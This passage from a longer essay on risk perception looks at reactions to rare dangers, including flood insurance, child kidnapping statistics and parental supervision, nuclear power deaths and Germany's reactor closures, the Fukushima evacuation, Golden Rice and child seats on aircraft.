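People can also take rare disasters too lightly. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026) notes that people tend either to overestimate how often such disasters happen or to dismiss them entirely. In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey found a similar split when they offered people insurance against unlikely losses. Some would pay nothing, and others would pay several times the expected loss.

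In 2014, the economist Justin Gallagher studied records of floods and flood insurance purchases from across the United States. In the year after a flood, the number of policies in the affected communities rose by about 9%. It then declined and was back to its old level after about nine years. In communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market, the increase was about a third as large. News of a flood therefore seems to lead people who weren't flooded to buy insurance too.

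Many homeowners soon drop their disaster insurance. Erwann Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that American flood policies typically lasted only two to four years, although people stayed in the same home for about seven. In California, about a third of homeowners had earthquake insurance in 1996, two years after a destructive earthquake in Los Angeles, but only about 12% had it a decade later. Insurers had raised prices and cut coverage after the earthquake, so some owners may have dropped their policies because the coverage was no longer worth the price.

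A few quiet years are not a good reason to drop flood insurance. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, it has a 90% chance of staying dry for the next ten years. A dry decade is therefore weak evidence that the risk has fallen. Over a 30-year mortgage, the same house has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once.

### Relying on recent events

A simple model can produce both too much fear and too little. Suppose that each year a person updates their estimate of the chance of a flood by giving 90% of the weight to last year's estimate and 10% to what has just happened:

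new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × (1 if there was a flood, 0 if not)

If the true chance of a flood is 1% a year and the person starts with the correct estimate, a flood raises that estimate to about 11%. It then falls to about 4% after ten years without a flood, 1% after 23 years and 0.1% after 45. Over a long time the estimates average 1%, but they are too low in roughly three years out of four and far too high after a flood. This resembles the button-pressing experiments, in which people often underweighted a rare loss because they hadn't seen it.

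Gallagher found that insurance purchases fit a model in which people forget older floods or never knew about them. Forgetting could also explain why Americans drove more for only about a year after September 2001. But the reactions faded at different speeds, from two months for train travel in Spain to nine years for flood insurance, so a single rate of forgetting can't fit them all. The causes may also differ. Many American homeowners who receive federal disaster aid have to buy flood insurance, which would raise sales after a flood even if nobody's estimate of the risk changed. Others may keep a policy for years only because it renews automatically.

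Behaviour alone can't show whether these people misjudged the odds. A homeowner without flood insurance may expect no flood, or may be unable to afford the premium. During a long wave of attacks in Israel, foreign tourists largely stopped using hotels there, while Israelis used them almost as often as before. Ayton and colleagues note that Israelis may have become less afraid with experience, but also that tourists could avoid the danger much more easily by holidaying elsewhere.

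In November 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues asked a national sample of Americans how likely they were to be hurt in a terrorist attack within the next year. The average answer was about 20%, which would have meant more than 50 million people hurt. Some people probably answered 50% because they had no idea, which would have raised the average. Even so, many Americans seem to have greatly overestimated the danger, though the average doesn't show whether those with the highest estimates were the ones who stopped flying.

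## Fear for children's safety and the loss of unsupervised time

Over several decades, parents in the United States and Britain have let children go out alone less and less. This change has lasted much longer than the change in Americans' driving habits after September 2001, which ended after about a year. Fear of kidnappers is a common explanation for the limits on children's freedom. The kidnappings parents fear are very rare, but it is less clear how much parents overestimate the risk or whether closer supervision has harmed children.

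### How often strangers kidnap children

National studies of missing children funded by the US Department of Justice use the term "stereotypical kidnapping" for the crime most people have in mind. In these cases, a stranger or slight acquaintance moves a child at least 20 feet or holds the child for at least an hour. A case counts only if the kidnapper also keeps the child overnight, takes the child at least 50 miles, demands a ransom, intends to keep the child permanently, or kills or tries to kill the child.

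The latest estimate is 182 victims in 2019, from Sedlak, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Fourth National Incidence Studies of Missing, Abducted, Runaway and Thrownaway Children (NISMART-4)*. The country had about 73 million children, so this is 2.5 per million a year, or roughly 1 in 22,000 over an 18-year childhood.

The estimate of 182 victims is very uncertain because the sample included only 28, and the 95% range runs from 52 to 306. Four small jurisdictions, which represented many places outside the sample, contributed 117 of the 182. Earlier studies estimated 115 victims in 1997 and 105 in 2011, but Sedlak and colleagues warn against inferring a rise. The rate of stranger kidnappings recorded by police, who use a looser definition, fell from 5.4 to 4.1 per million children between 2011 and 2019.

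*Child Victims of Stereotypical Kidnappings Known to Law Enforcement in 2011* (Wolak, Finkelhor and Sedlak, 2016) found that half of the cases were sexually motivated crimes against girls aged 12 to 17. Most victims weren't small children snatched from a playground, and only 18% were aged 6 to 11. About a third of victims were in a public place when the crime began, and another third were at home or wherever they were spending the night. Only 16% lived with both parents, compared with 62% of all children. Taken at face value, this means a child living with both parents faced roughly an eighth of the risk other children did, although the figures come from just 46 victims.

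Kidnappers killed 8% of the victims in 2011. If they killed the same share in 2019, about 15 children died, or 0.2 micromorts per child. Traffic crashes killed more than 1,000 American children aged 14 or under that year, or about 17 micromorts per child. Driving a child to school to avoid kidnappers is therefore a poor way to prevent deaths, unless it also protects the child from traffic on the walk.

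Children are also in much more danger from people they know than from strangers. According to the National Children's Alliance's *Annual 2019 National Statistics* (2020), centres that help abused children recorded about 290,000 alleged offenders in 2019. Almost 90% were parents, other relatives or other people the child knew. The centres listed the rest as "unknown", which may include both strangers and people whose relationship to the child was not recorded.

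Much larger figures for kidnapping come from broader definitions. *Nonfamily Abducted Children*, from an earlier round of the national studies, estimates that people outside the family abducted 58,200 children in a year, of whom 115 were victims of stereotypical kidnappings. The larger number can include a teenager whom an acquaintance holds by force for an hour. Two people could therefore cite the same study and give figures that differ by a factor of about 500. Parents and other relatives abducted another 203,900 children in 1999, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Kidnapping and Missing Children*, but in 43% of these cases the child's caretaker didn't consider the child missing.

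### What parents fear

In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 28% of American parents were extremely or very worried that someone might kidnap their child, and 40% were as worried about their child having anxiety or depression. The survey measured worry, so it doesn't show whether parents overestimate the number of kidnappings. Heavy news coverage of violent crime may add to the worry.

Some parents are more afraid of being reported than of kidnapping. Lenore Skenazy co-founded Let Grow, a group that campaigns for children's independence. In *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Protect Parents and Promote Childhood Independence*, a 2026 statement from the congressman's office, she says parents often tell her that they don't fear kidnapping, but do fear that someone will see their child outside and call child protective services. These parents could judge the danger correctly and still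 keep their children inside, because other people might overestimate it.

### Moral disapproval and judgments of danger

People may think an unsupervised child is in more danger when they disapprove of the parent. *No Child Left Alone* (Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka, 2016) tested this in six experiments. According to the University of California, Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016), the researchers asked 1,328 people online to read about children who were alone for less than an hour. In one scenario, a 10-month-old slept for 15 minutes in a cool car in a gym's underground garage. In another, an 8-year-old read a book for 45 minutes in a coffee shop a block from home.

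Within each scenario, the researchers changed only the reason for the parent's absence. In one version, a car hit the mother and briefly knocked her unconscious. In the others, she had left to work, volunteer for a charity, relax or meet a lover. Participants rated the danger to the child from 1 to 10.

The average danger rating was 6.99, and the most common was 10. People thought the child was in more danger if the mother had left on purpose than if she had been in an accident, and in the most danger if she was meeting a lover. In one scenario, the average was 5.47 for the accident and 8.28 for the affair, according to Macmillan Community, a website for teachers. Moral judgments followed the same order. Participants rated the wrongness of the mother's conduct at about 3 out of 10 after the accident and, according to Schneier on Security's *Confusing Security Risks with Moral Judgments* (2016),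 nearly 8 when she was with her lover.

The researchers wondered whether people were using the danger scale to express disapproval because they had no other way to express it. They asked some participants to rate the mother's morality separately, but the reason for her absence then affected the danger ratings even more. When the parent was a father, people treated an absence for work more like an accidental one, perhaps because they thought men had less choice about working.

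Thomas and colleagues argue that children should be safer when parents leave them on purpose than by accident, since a parent who plans to leave can give the child a phone or park in the shade. Deaths from heatstroke in cars support this. Of the American children who died this way, about half had been forgotten by a caregiver and only about a fifth had been knowingly left. Parents surely leave children in cars on purpose far more often than they forget them, so the difference in risk per occasion must be even larger.

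Another explanation, from commenters on the economics site Econlib (2016), is that a parent's reason for leaving may be evidence of how careful the parent is. Someone who leaves a baby to meet a lover could be careless in other ways. Participants may also have assumed that paramedics treating the mother would soon look for her child. If so, the ratings could be partly reasonable, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical.

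A later experiment on COVID-19 makes the commenters' explanation less likely. In *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023) asked 841 Americans to judge the risk of infection in various situations. In one, a man called Joe was stuck in a lift for 25 minutes with five strangers. Depending on the version, he had left his flat to help an elderly neighbour, send a work document or buy cocaine. The exposure was the same in each version, but across the situations people thought infection was more likely when they disapproved of the reason for the exposure. The effects were small, and some participants may have guessed that a man buying cocaine was less likely to wear a mask.

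Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that moral disapproval can make people feel that a child is in more danger, but they don't show that it changes how often people think children come to harm. In a better test, researchers would tell participants exactly what precautions the parent had taken and ask how many of a million children in that situation would come to harm.

Thomas also claims that Americans have raised their estimates of the danger over the years to justify their disapproval of a practice that used to be normal. This claim is plausible, and the process could reinforce itself, since people who think a practice is dangerous have more reason to condemn it. But the experiments couldn't test the claim, because they didn't compare people's judgments in different decades.

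### The decline of independence and its effects

The decline in independent travel is clearest in English surveys. In 1971, 86% of parents of primary school children let them come home from school alone. The share fell to 35% in 1990 and 25% in 2010. In the United States, 48% of children aged 5 to 14 walked or cycled to school in 1969, compared with 13% in 2009, though some of these children went with an adult.

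Fear of kidnappers can explain only part of this. Transport researcher Noreen McDonald estimated that longer distances to school accounted for about half of the American decline up to 2001. In 1990, English parents mentioned traffic more often than strangers as a reason for not letting children travel alone, and traffic is a much larger danger. Evidence on play is weaker. The Office of Congressman Blake Moore says that children get 50% less unstructured outdoor play than in the 1970s, but cites no source.

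In 2023 Peter Gray, David Lancy and David Bjorklund argued in the *Journal of Pediatrics* that the loss of independent activity was a major cause of rising anxiety, depression and suicide among young people. They thought children were losing both the immediate happiness of playing without adults and the chance to learn, by solving their own problems, that they can influence what happens to them. People who believe they have this influence tend to be less anxious.

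Gray and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the fact that children's independence fell over the same decades that mental illness rose. School pressure and screen time also rose, so the trends alone can't show which of these changes was responsible. The timing also doesn't fit very well, because most of the English decline in independent travel happened before 1990, whereas depression among American teenagers rose fastest after about 2012. Gray and colleagues could reply that the damage builds up slowly, but unless they specify how long it takes, that explanation would fit almost any pattern.

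Comparing children who have more freedom with those who have less doesn't establish the effect of that freedom, because an anxious child may not want to go out and parents may protect a child who is already struggling. Some kinds of unsupervised time have also received little research. Doi, Fujiwara and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between Leaving Children at Home Alone and Their Mental Health*, noted that few studies had examined how being home alone affects children, even though Japan doesn't prohibit it. Being alone in a flat is also very different from playing outside with friends.

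An experiment could give a clearer answer if schools asked randomly chosen classes to do something new without an adult each week, such as going to a shop, and measured the children's anxiety over the following year. This would test whether a little more independence helps now, but it wouldn't show how much of the rise in anxiety since the 1960s came from losing it.

### Whether supervision keeps kidnappings rare

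Kidnappings may be rare partly because parents watch their children so closely. Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg made a similar argument about traffic in 1990. Far fewer British children were dying on the roads than in 1971, which they attributed to parents keeping children away from traffic rather than to safer streets.

For kidnappings that supervision could prevent,

kidnappings = unsupervised hours × kidnappings per unsupervised hour

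If children spend half as many hours unsupervised and the number of kidnappings stays the same, the risk of kidnapping per unsupervised hour doubles. The national studies found no clear change in the number of kidnappings between 1997 and 2019, but nobody has a good count of unsupervised hours from which to calculate the hourly risk.

Supervision outdoors can't be the whole explanation, since so many victims were at home when the crime began. It also can't easily explain why the share of victims who died fell from 40% in 1997 to 8% in 2011, because survival depends on what happens after the kidnapping. Better technology may have helped, as Wolak and colleagues report that mobile phones, the internet and similar tools helped police solve the crimes against two-thirds of the 2011 victims.

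Even if supervision is extremely effective, the risk of death without it would still be small. If supervision now prevents nine out of ten kidnappings, there would be about 1,820 victims a year without it. If 8% of them died, the risk would be 2 micromorts per child, compared with 17 from traffic. But kidnappers also sexually assaulted or exploited 63% of the 2011 victims, and parents can reasonably want to prevent that even when the child would survive.

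To find out how much supervision protects children, researchers would need to record where children of each age spend time alone and for how long. They would then compare crimes against children per hour spent alone in places with similar crime rates but different customs about supervision. Kidnappings are too rare to be a practical measure, since a state with a million children would typically have only two or three a year. Researchers would get an answer sooner by counting assaults by strangers and injuries to pedestrians, which are more common.

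### Laws protecting children's independence

American parents have faced arrest or investigation for letting children do things alone. Moore's office lists the cases of a South Carolina mother whose 9-year-old was playing in a park and a Georgia mother whose 10-year-old went for a walk. In Virginia, police came to a family's door after a girl walked home from the library, according to Reason's *Free-Range Kids in Virginia, Connecticut, and Illinois Celebrate*.

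Several states have passed laws to prevent such cases. The laws generally say that parents don't commit neglect merely by letting a child do something reasonable alone, such as walking to school. Utah passed the first in 2018. Creators' *More States Making It Legal to Play Outside* lists seven more states that had done so before 2025: Oklahoma, Texas, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Montana and Virginia. Georgia, Florida and Missouri followed in 2025. By May 2026, Skenazy counted 13 states, including Indiana. That month, Moore and two colleagues introduced a federal bill that would limit the definition of neglect in a similar way and encourage states to train child welfare staff.

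Mississippi, by contrast, has a law that punishes caregivers who fail to watch a child properly if the child is seriously injured, as described in *Mississippi law increases penalties for failing to supervise children* (Smith, 2026). A state could sensibly have one law that protects reasonable decisions and another that punishes careless ones. But if punishment depends on an injury, two parents could take the same risk and only the one whose child was hurt would face charges.

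States also disagree about when a child can be left home alone. *Child abuse and neglect experts' determination* (Jennissen, Evans and colleagues, 2018) found that only 14 states had a law or guideline on the minimum age, which ranged from 6 to 14. The new independence laws may reassure parents who fear the authorities, but they do little for those who fear kidnappers. Researchers could test whether the laws work by comparing how neglect reports and children's time outdoors change after a law passes with changes over the same period in states without one.

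### Heart screening for young athletes

Parents also worry about sudden cardiac death in sport. In January 2023, the American football player Damar Hamlin collapsed during a televised game after a blow to the chest disrupted his heartbeat. Fiedorek, Eble and Daily (2026) recall in *When Fear Feels Like Fact* a surge of anxious families at their pediatric heart clinics in Arkansas. The danger to other athletes hadn't changed, and heart screening couldn't have predicted Hamlin's collapse, because this kind of injury can happen to a healthy heart.

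Fiedorek and colleagues cite estimates of 0.24 to 6.8 sudden cardiac deaths per 100,000 young athletes a year, or 2.4 to 68 micromorts. They suggest telling families that one or two of 50,000 young athletes may have a cardiac arrest in a year, while dozens of teenagers die driving to practice. This comparison is misleading if "dozens" refers to the same 50,000, because about 2,400 Americans aged 13 to 19 died in crashes in 2019, which is about 4 in 50,000, or 80 micromorts, for all journeys. The highest estimate of the cardiac risk is almost as large as the traffic risk, and the lowest is less than a thirtieth of it.

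Screening can still do more harm than good when a disease is rare. If a test wrongly flags 3% of healthy athletes, about 3,000 of every 100,000 will need further tests or have to stop playing for a while. Even perfect treatment would prevent at most seven deaths a year among the 100,000, and perhaps none. Some children would also give up sport and lose its health benefits.

Evidence on whether screening young athletes saves lives is mixed. Italy made it compulsory in 1982, and researchers in the Veneto region found that sudden cardiac deaths among young athletes fell by almost 90% over the next two decades. Israel required screening from 1997, but a 2011 study found about the same death rate in the 12 years before and after the law. Deaths had been unusually common in the two years before the law, and the Israeli researchers noted that they would have concluded that screening worked if they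 had used only those years as their baseline.

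## Nuclear power, modified crops and safety rules: what caution cost and saved

Compulsory heart screening is one of many rules that governments have adopted to prevent rare deaths. Such public decisions affect far more people than one family's choices, and they can move a danger elsewhere as well as reduce it. Researchers have tried to count the lives saved and lost through a few of these decisions. Some cautious decisions seem to have caused more deaths than they prevented, but governments have also ignored good warnings for decades, sometimes with much worse results.

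### How alarm becomes law

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a fear can spread until politicians find it very hard to resist. When some people say that something is dangerous, others find the danger easier to call to mind, so they think it more likely and repeat the claim. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade and think two motives drive it. People who know little about a danger rely on what others seem to believe (an informational cascade). People also go along with an alarm, or keep quiet, because disagreeing would make them look callous (a reputational cascade).

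As few as two people can start an informational cascade. Suppose a waste dump is harmless, and each resident has a private clue that is right two times out of three. The residents speak in turn. If the first two both say the dump is dangerous, the third should agree even if her own clue suggests it is safe, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same. The chance that the first two are both wrong is 1/9. If they disagree, the process starts again with the third person, and overall the neighbourhood ends up wrong one time in five. A resident judging alone would be wrong one time in three, so the group does better, but a thousand residents who agree may be relying on the clues of only two.

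Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had put more than 21,000 tons of waste in an old canal, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the school board for $1. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain and snow. Tests found carcinogens in nearby basements, at low levels that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening. But newspapers carried frightening stories, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, went door to door organising protests.

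In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave. The other residents asked why it was safe for them to stay. The governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. In 1980 someone leaked a study, not yet reviewed by other scientists, that had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites, with a budget of $1.6 billion over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

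Reviewers later rejected the chromosome study, and Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone. Later evidence is less reassuring. In 2008 New York's health department reported somewhat more birth defects than expected among children whose mothers had lived there, though the numbers were small. In 2011 the economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found that cleaning up Superfund sites reduced birth defects among babies born nearby by about 20 to 25%, a benefit that analyses counting only cancers would miss.

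There is a similar dispute about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that it would give cancer to one in 4,200 of the preschool children exposed to it. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. By then parents had stopped buying apples, and Alar's maker had withdrawn it. Kuran and Sunstein treat this as a costly false alarm, but they also cite the scientists David Rall and Philip Landrigan, who thought the case against Alar was scientifically sound. Even the EPA's lowest estimate was four times the one-in-a-million risk that American regulators have often treated as negligible.

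Kuran and Sunstein say that their theory doesn't depend on any one example, and that cascades can also draw attention to real problems that people have neglected. That is true, but it means the theory can't be used to tell true beliefs from false ones, since both could spread in the same way. To protect the government from false beliefs, they recommend peer review, cost–benefit analysis and more insulation of civil servants from public pressure. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, goes further and argues that sensible laws will follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgments. This approach works best where the statistics are good, and it gives little weight to the fairness and consent that Slovic thought people were judging.

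### Deaths per unit of electricity

Nuclear power has fairly good statistics. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is about as much as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
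| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and 2,314 from the Fukushima accident of 2011. Dividing by all the nuclear electricity that the world produced from 1965 to 2021 gives

(433 + 2,314) ÷ 96,876 ≈ 0.03

Almost all the Fukushima deaths in this total came from the evacuation, which therefore accounts for about 84% of the deaths attributed to nuclear power.

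The figure of 433 deaths from Chernobyl is very uncertain. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* counts 30 workers and firefighters who died within weeks, 19 who survived radiation sickness and died later from various causes, and up to 385 people who may eventually die of thyroid cancer after drinking contaminated milk as children. Other estimates, from 4,000 to 60,000, assume that even a tiny dose of radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer, which would add up to many deaths across a continent. A United Nations scientific committee found no persuasive evidence of such deaths in the general population, but an increase that small would be very hard to detect.

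The ranking is the same whoever is right. Even if Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, nuclear power would have caused about 0.64 deaths per terawatt-hour, less than a quarter of the rate for gas. Nuclear accidents would have had to kill nearly 300,000 people to match that rate.

The rates for fossil fuels come from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have strict pollution controls. Applying them to the world's electricity in 2021 gives 280,000 deaths, but Our World in Data calculates from newer research that the real number was between 1.1 and 2.55 million. These deaths are statistical too, because doctors can't trace a particular patient's death to a particular power station.

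Even a long record may not include a rare disaster. Hydropower accidents killed about 176,000 people between 1965 and 2021, and a single dam failure in China in 1975 caused 171,000 of those deaths. Without that accident, hydropower's death rate would be about 0.04, the same as wind's. The table therefore won't reassure people who fear a single disastrous year, like many of the League members in Oregon, though they would need to say how likely such a year is.

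### Germany's reactor closures

Germany had 17 working reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident. It closed eight of them almost immediately and two more by the end of 2017. To estimate the effects of these closures, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model to predict each power station's hourly output from conditions such as demand, fuel prices and the weather. They then compared its predictions with and without the closures.

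The closures cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Germany replaced it mainly with electricity from hard coal (28.5 terawatt-hours), imports (10.2) and gas (8.3). The economists used the power stations' emissions and published estimates of the harm from those emissions to calculate that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for deaths from pollution, $1.8 billion for climate damage and $1.6 billion for higher operating costs. The benefit of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was worth only about $0.2 billion.

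The number of deaths is uncertain. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the power stations, they estimated the cost of deaths at $4.3 billion a year, or about 540 deaths at the $7.9 million they assumed for each life. They preferred their higher estimate because it included more pollutants and a better account of how pollution travels, while the monitor method counted only people living within 20 kilometres. The published version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), puts the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

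The most debatable assumption concerns wind and solar power. If closing the reactors led Germany to build more wind and solar farms, some of the lost electricity was replaced cleanly. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the closures led to an extra 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by the end of the period, their estimate of the cost fell only to $10.4 billion. Supporters of the closures could reply that the anti-nuclear movement drove much of Germany's overall investment in renewables, a claim that can't be tested with a model of power stations. But Germany could have kept its targets for renewables and closed coal plants first.

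Jarvis and colleagues also calculated how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. They assumed that the policy brought forward the end of nuclear power by about ten years and so reduced nuclear output for 21 years in all. At $12 billion a year, the closures would cost about $250 billion. The highest estimates of Fukushima's cost are around $750 billion, so the chance of a similar accident in Germany over those 21 years would have to be about one in three. At €3 billion a year, the lowest figure in the published range, the chance would still have to be roughly 9%.

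One study they cite estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors. If they were as dangerous as the average, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years was between 0.4% and 1%. Even with the lowest estimate of what the closures cost and a 1% chance of an accident, the accident would have to cost about $7 trillion for the policy to break even. An accident in a densely populated part of Germany could well cost more than Fukushima did, but a figure ten times as high is hard to defend.

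Germans had some reason to revise their opinion of nuclear power in 2011. Chancellor Angela Merkel, who had extended the reactors' lives the year before, said that Fukushima had changed her mind because it happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. It was reasonable to raise one's estimate of the risk on those grounds, but not by nearly enough to justify closing the reactors. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the closures. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that they may have lacked information about the costs, and that reactor accidents are easier to see than deaths from air pollution, which are hard to trace to any power station.

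### Evacuation and shutdown in Japan

More than 160,000 people left the area around the Fukushima plant, some under orders and some by choice. The Japanese government attributes one death to radiation. By 2020 it had attributed 2,313 deaths to the evacuation, through stress, disrupted medical care and moves out of nursing homes.

The second number is a count of legal decisions. According to the *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, a local committee certifies a "disaster-related death" after the family applies, without uniform standards and sometimes without a medical evaluation. The region was also recovering from an earthquake and tsunami, which may have contributed to some of these deaths. *A Comparison of the Contents of Disaster Nursing Practices and Perceived Difficulties* reports about 1,400 disaster-related deaths in Iwate and Miyagi, the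 two other prefectures that the tsunami hit hardest, or about one for every ten people the disaster killed directly there. At that ratio, Fukushima, where about 1,600 people died directly, would have had only about 160. So if the committees in the three prefectures used roughly similar standards, the nuclear accident and the response to it probably account for most of the 2,313.

Moving the sick and the very old was the most dangerous part of the Fukushima evacuation. According to the symposium, 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after they were evacuated, and 17 more died within three months. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* describes patients who died of kidney failure and hypothermia after hurried bus journeys, though they had not received excessive radiation. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst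 Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, followed residents of five homes and found that their death rate was about 2.7 times as high after the accident as before. The rate rose far more in some homes than in others, which suggests that better preparation could have saved many of the residents who died.

Nobody knows how many people radiation would have harmed if everyone had stayed. Officials ordered the first evacuations while the reactors were still out of control, so they can't be blamed for not foreseeing how low the doses would be. But moving frail patients at once, without a doctor or a bed at their destination, was much harder to justify than moving healthy families.

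Japan also shut down its other reactors, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) compared regions and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total was about 4,600, roughly twice the number attributed to the evacuation.

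The estimate of 1,280 deaths depends on higher prices being the reason people used less electricity. The government was also urging people to save electricity, and Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people turned off their air conditioning. Regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power tended to have both steeper price rises and more pressure to save, so the two effects are hard to separate. Either way, these people died because of a shortage of electricity. The estimate also leaves out any deaths from the extra coal, oil and gas Japan burned.

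Several governments have since changed course. In February 2025 Japan dropped its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible, and in January 2026 the company that ran the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at another site. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. Germany still closed its last three reactors in 2023, and Taiwan closed its last in May 2025. In a referendum that August, a majority voted to restart Taiwan's reactor, but there were too few votes in favor for the measure to pass. The price and security of energy were a major reason for the reversals, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the reversals aren't good evidence that people fear accidents less.

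### Genetically modified crops

Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale since 1996, and nobody has shown that eating an approved one has made people ill. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that these crops were riskier to human health than conventional ones. The committee also compared trends in cancer, obesity, allergies and other conditions in North America and western Europe. North Americans had eaten modified foods for years and western Europeans had eaten very little, but the committee found no pattern that the crops would explain. This comparison could have detected a large effect, but other differences in diet and medicine could easily have hidden a small one. The committee did find environmental problems, such as weeds that had become resistant to the herbicides used with some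 crops.

Caution has sometimes been useful. In the 1990s a seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed. Tests showed that people with nut allergies reacted to the new protein, and the company abandoned the product before selling any. A test like this costs little and looks for a specific danger. It is harder to justify keeping a crop off the market for years because of harms that nobody has specified.

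Golden Rice is the best-known example of delay. Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced it in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and they intended it for poor children whose diets lack the vitamin. Severe deficiency can cause blindness and death. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because it had not introduced the rice.

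The main objection to their estimate is that they assumed the rice was available from the early 2000s. The first version contained very little beta-carotene. A version with up to 23 times as much appeared in 2005, but breeders still had to cross it into varieties that farmers wanted, and as late as 2014 its yields in trials were lower than those of local rice. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover have argued that these difficulties delayed it more than activists did. Supporters reply that regulation slowed the breeding. Vandals also destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. But some of the 1.4 million years would have been lost even if nobody had opposed the rice.

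The benefits of Golden Rice are uncertain too. In 2006 Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that it could reduce India's burden of vitamin A deficiency by 9% to 59%, depending on how many people ate it and how much beta-carotene was left in the rice when they did. Other methods also work. In the Philippines, the proportion of young children with the deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without any Golden Rice, while the government was giving out vitamin capsules.

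In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing of Golden Rice, which is modified to provide vitamin A. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit and halted cultivation until the government could show that it had followed the proper procedures and that the rice was safe. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already accepted the rice as safe to eat. Proof of safety is hard to provide because no number of harmless meals can rule out every possible harm. The court's order also didn't require anyone to estimate how many children might go without vitamin A while cultivation was halted.

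### Child seats on aircraft

Safety rules can also cause deaths by making the safer option more expensive. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, the US government tightened airport security, although investigators had found no sign of a bomb or missile. Kuran and Sunstein thought the new measures could cause deaths by leading travellers to drive instead of fly. They had no estimate of how many people would switch, but researchers have since studied a similar problem in detail.

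US airlines let children under two fly free on a parent's lap. In a crash or severe turbulence, a parent can't hold on to them, and in 1989 a child travelling this way died in a crash at Sioux City, Iowa. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later planned to require child seats, so parents would have had to buy the child a ticket. In 2003 Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman estimated that the rule would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year.

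They also found that each extra dollar a family paid per round trip would add $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. A $200 ticket for the child would therefore add nearly $1.3 billion. The $6.4 million figure also implies that families with small children made about 2.6 million round trips a year (0.4 × 6.4 million).

The rule does more harm than good if enough of these families drive instead. The break-even point is

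share of families switching = 0.4 ÷ (2.6 million × extra road deaths per switched trip)

The threshold is about 5% if each switched trip adds three micromorts, and about 10% if it adds one and a half. Newman and colleagues put it in this range, and thought it unlikely to exceed 15% under any reasonable assumptions about distances, drivers and how well the seats work.

The threshold could be much lower if we count everyone in the car. At Savage's average of 7.3 deaths per billion passenger miles, a family of three driving 1,000 miles faces about 22 micromorts in total, so the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than 0.7% of families switched to driving. Parents with a baby probably drive more carefully than average, but even at half the usual risk the threshold would be about 1.4%.

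The argument is weakest on how many families would drive instead of fly, because nobody has tried making child seats compulsory on planes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and has long wanted the rule, doubts that many would. But a third ticket can raise a couple's fares by half, so at least one family in 50 would probably change its plans, though some of these would stay at home and avoid the risk of driving. The FAA dropped the proposal in 2005 because it expected more deaths on the roads. It still advises parents to buy a seat for the child, which is good advice for a family that will fly anyway.

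### The cost of saving a life

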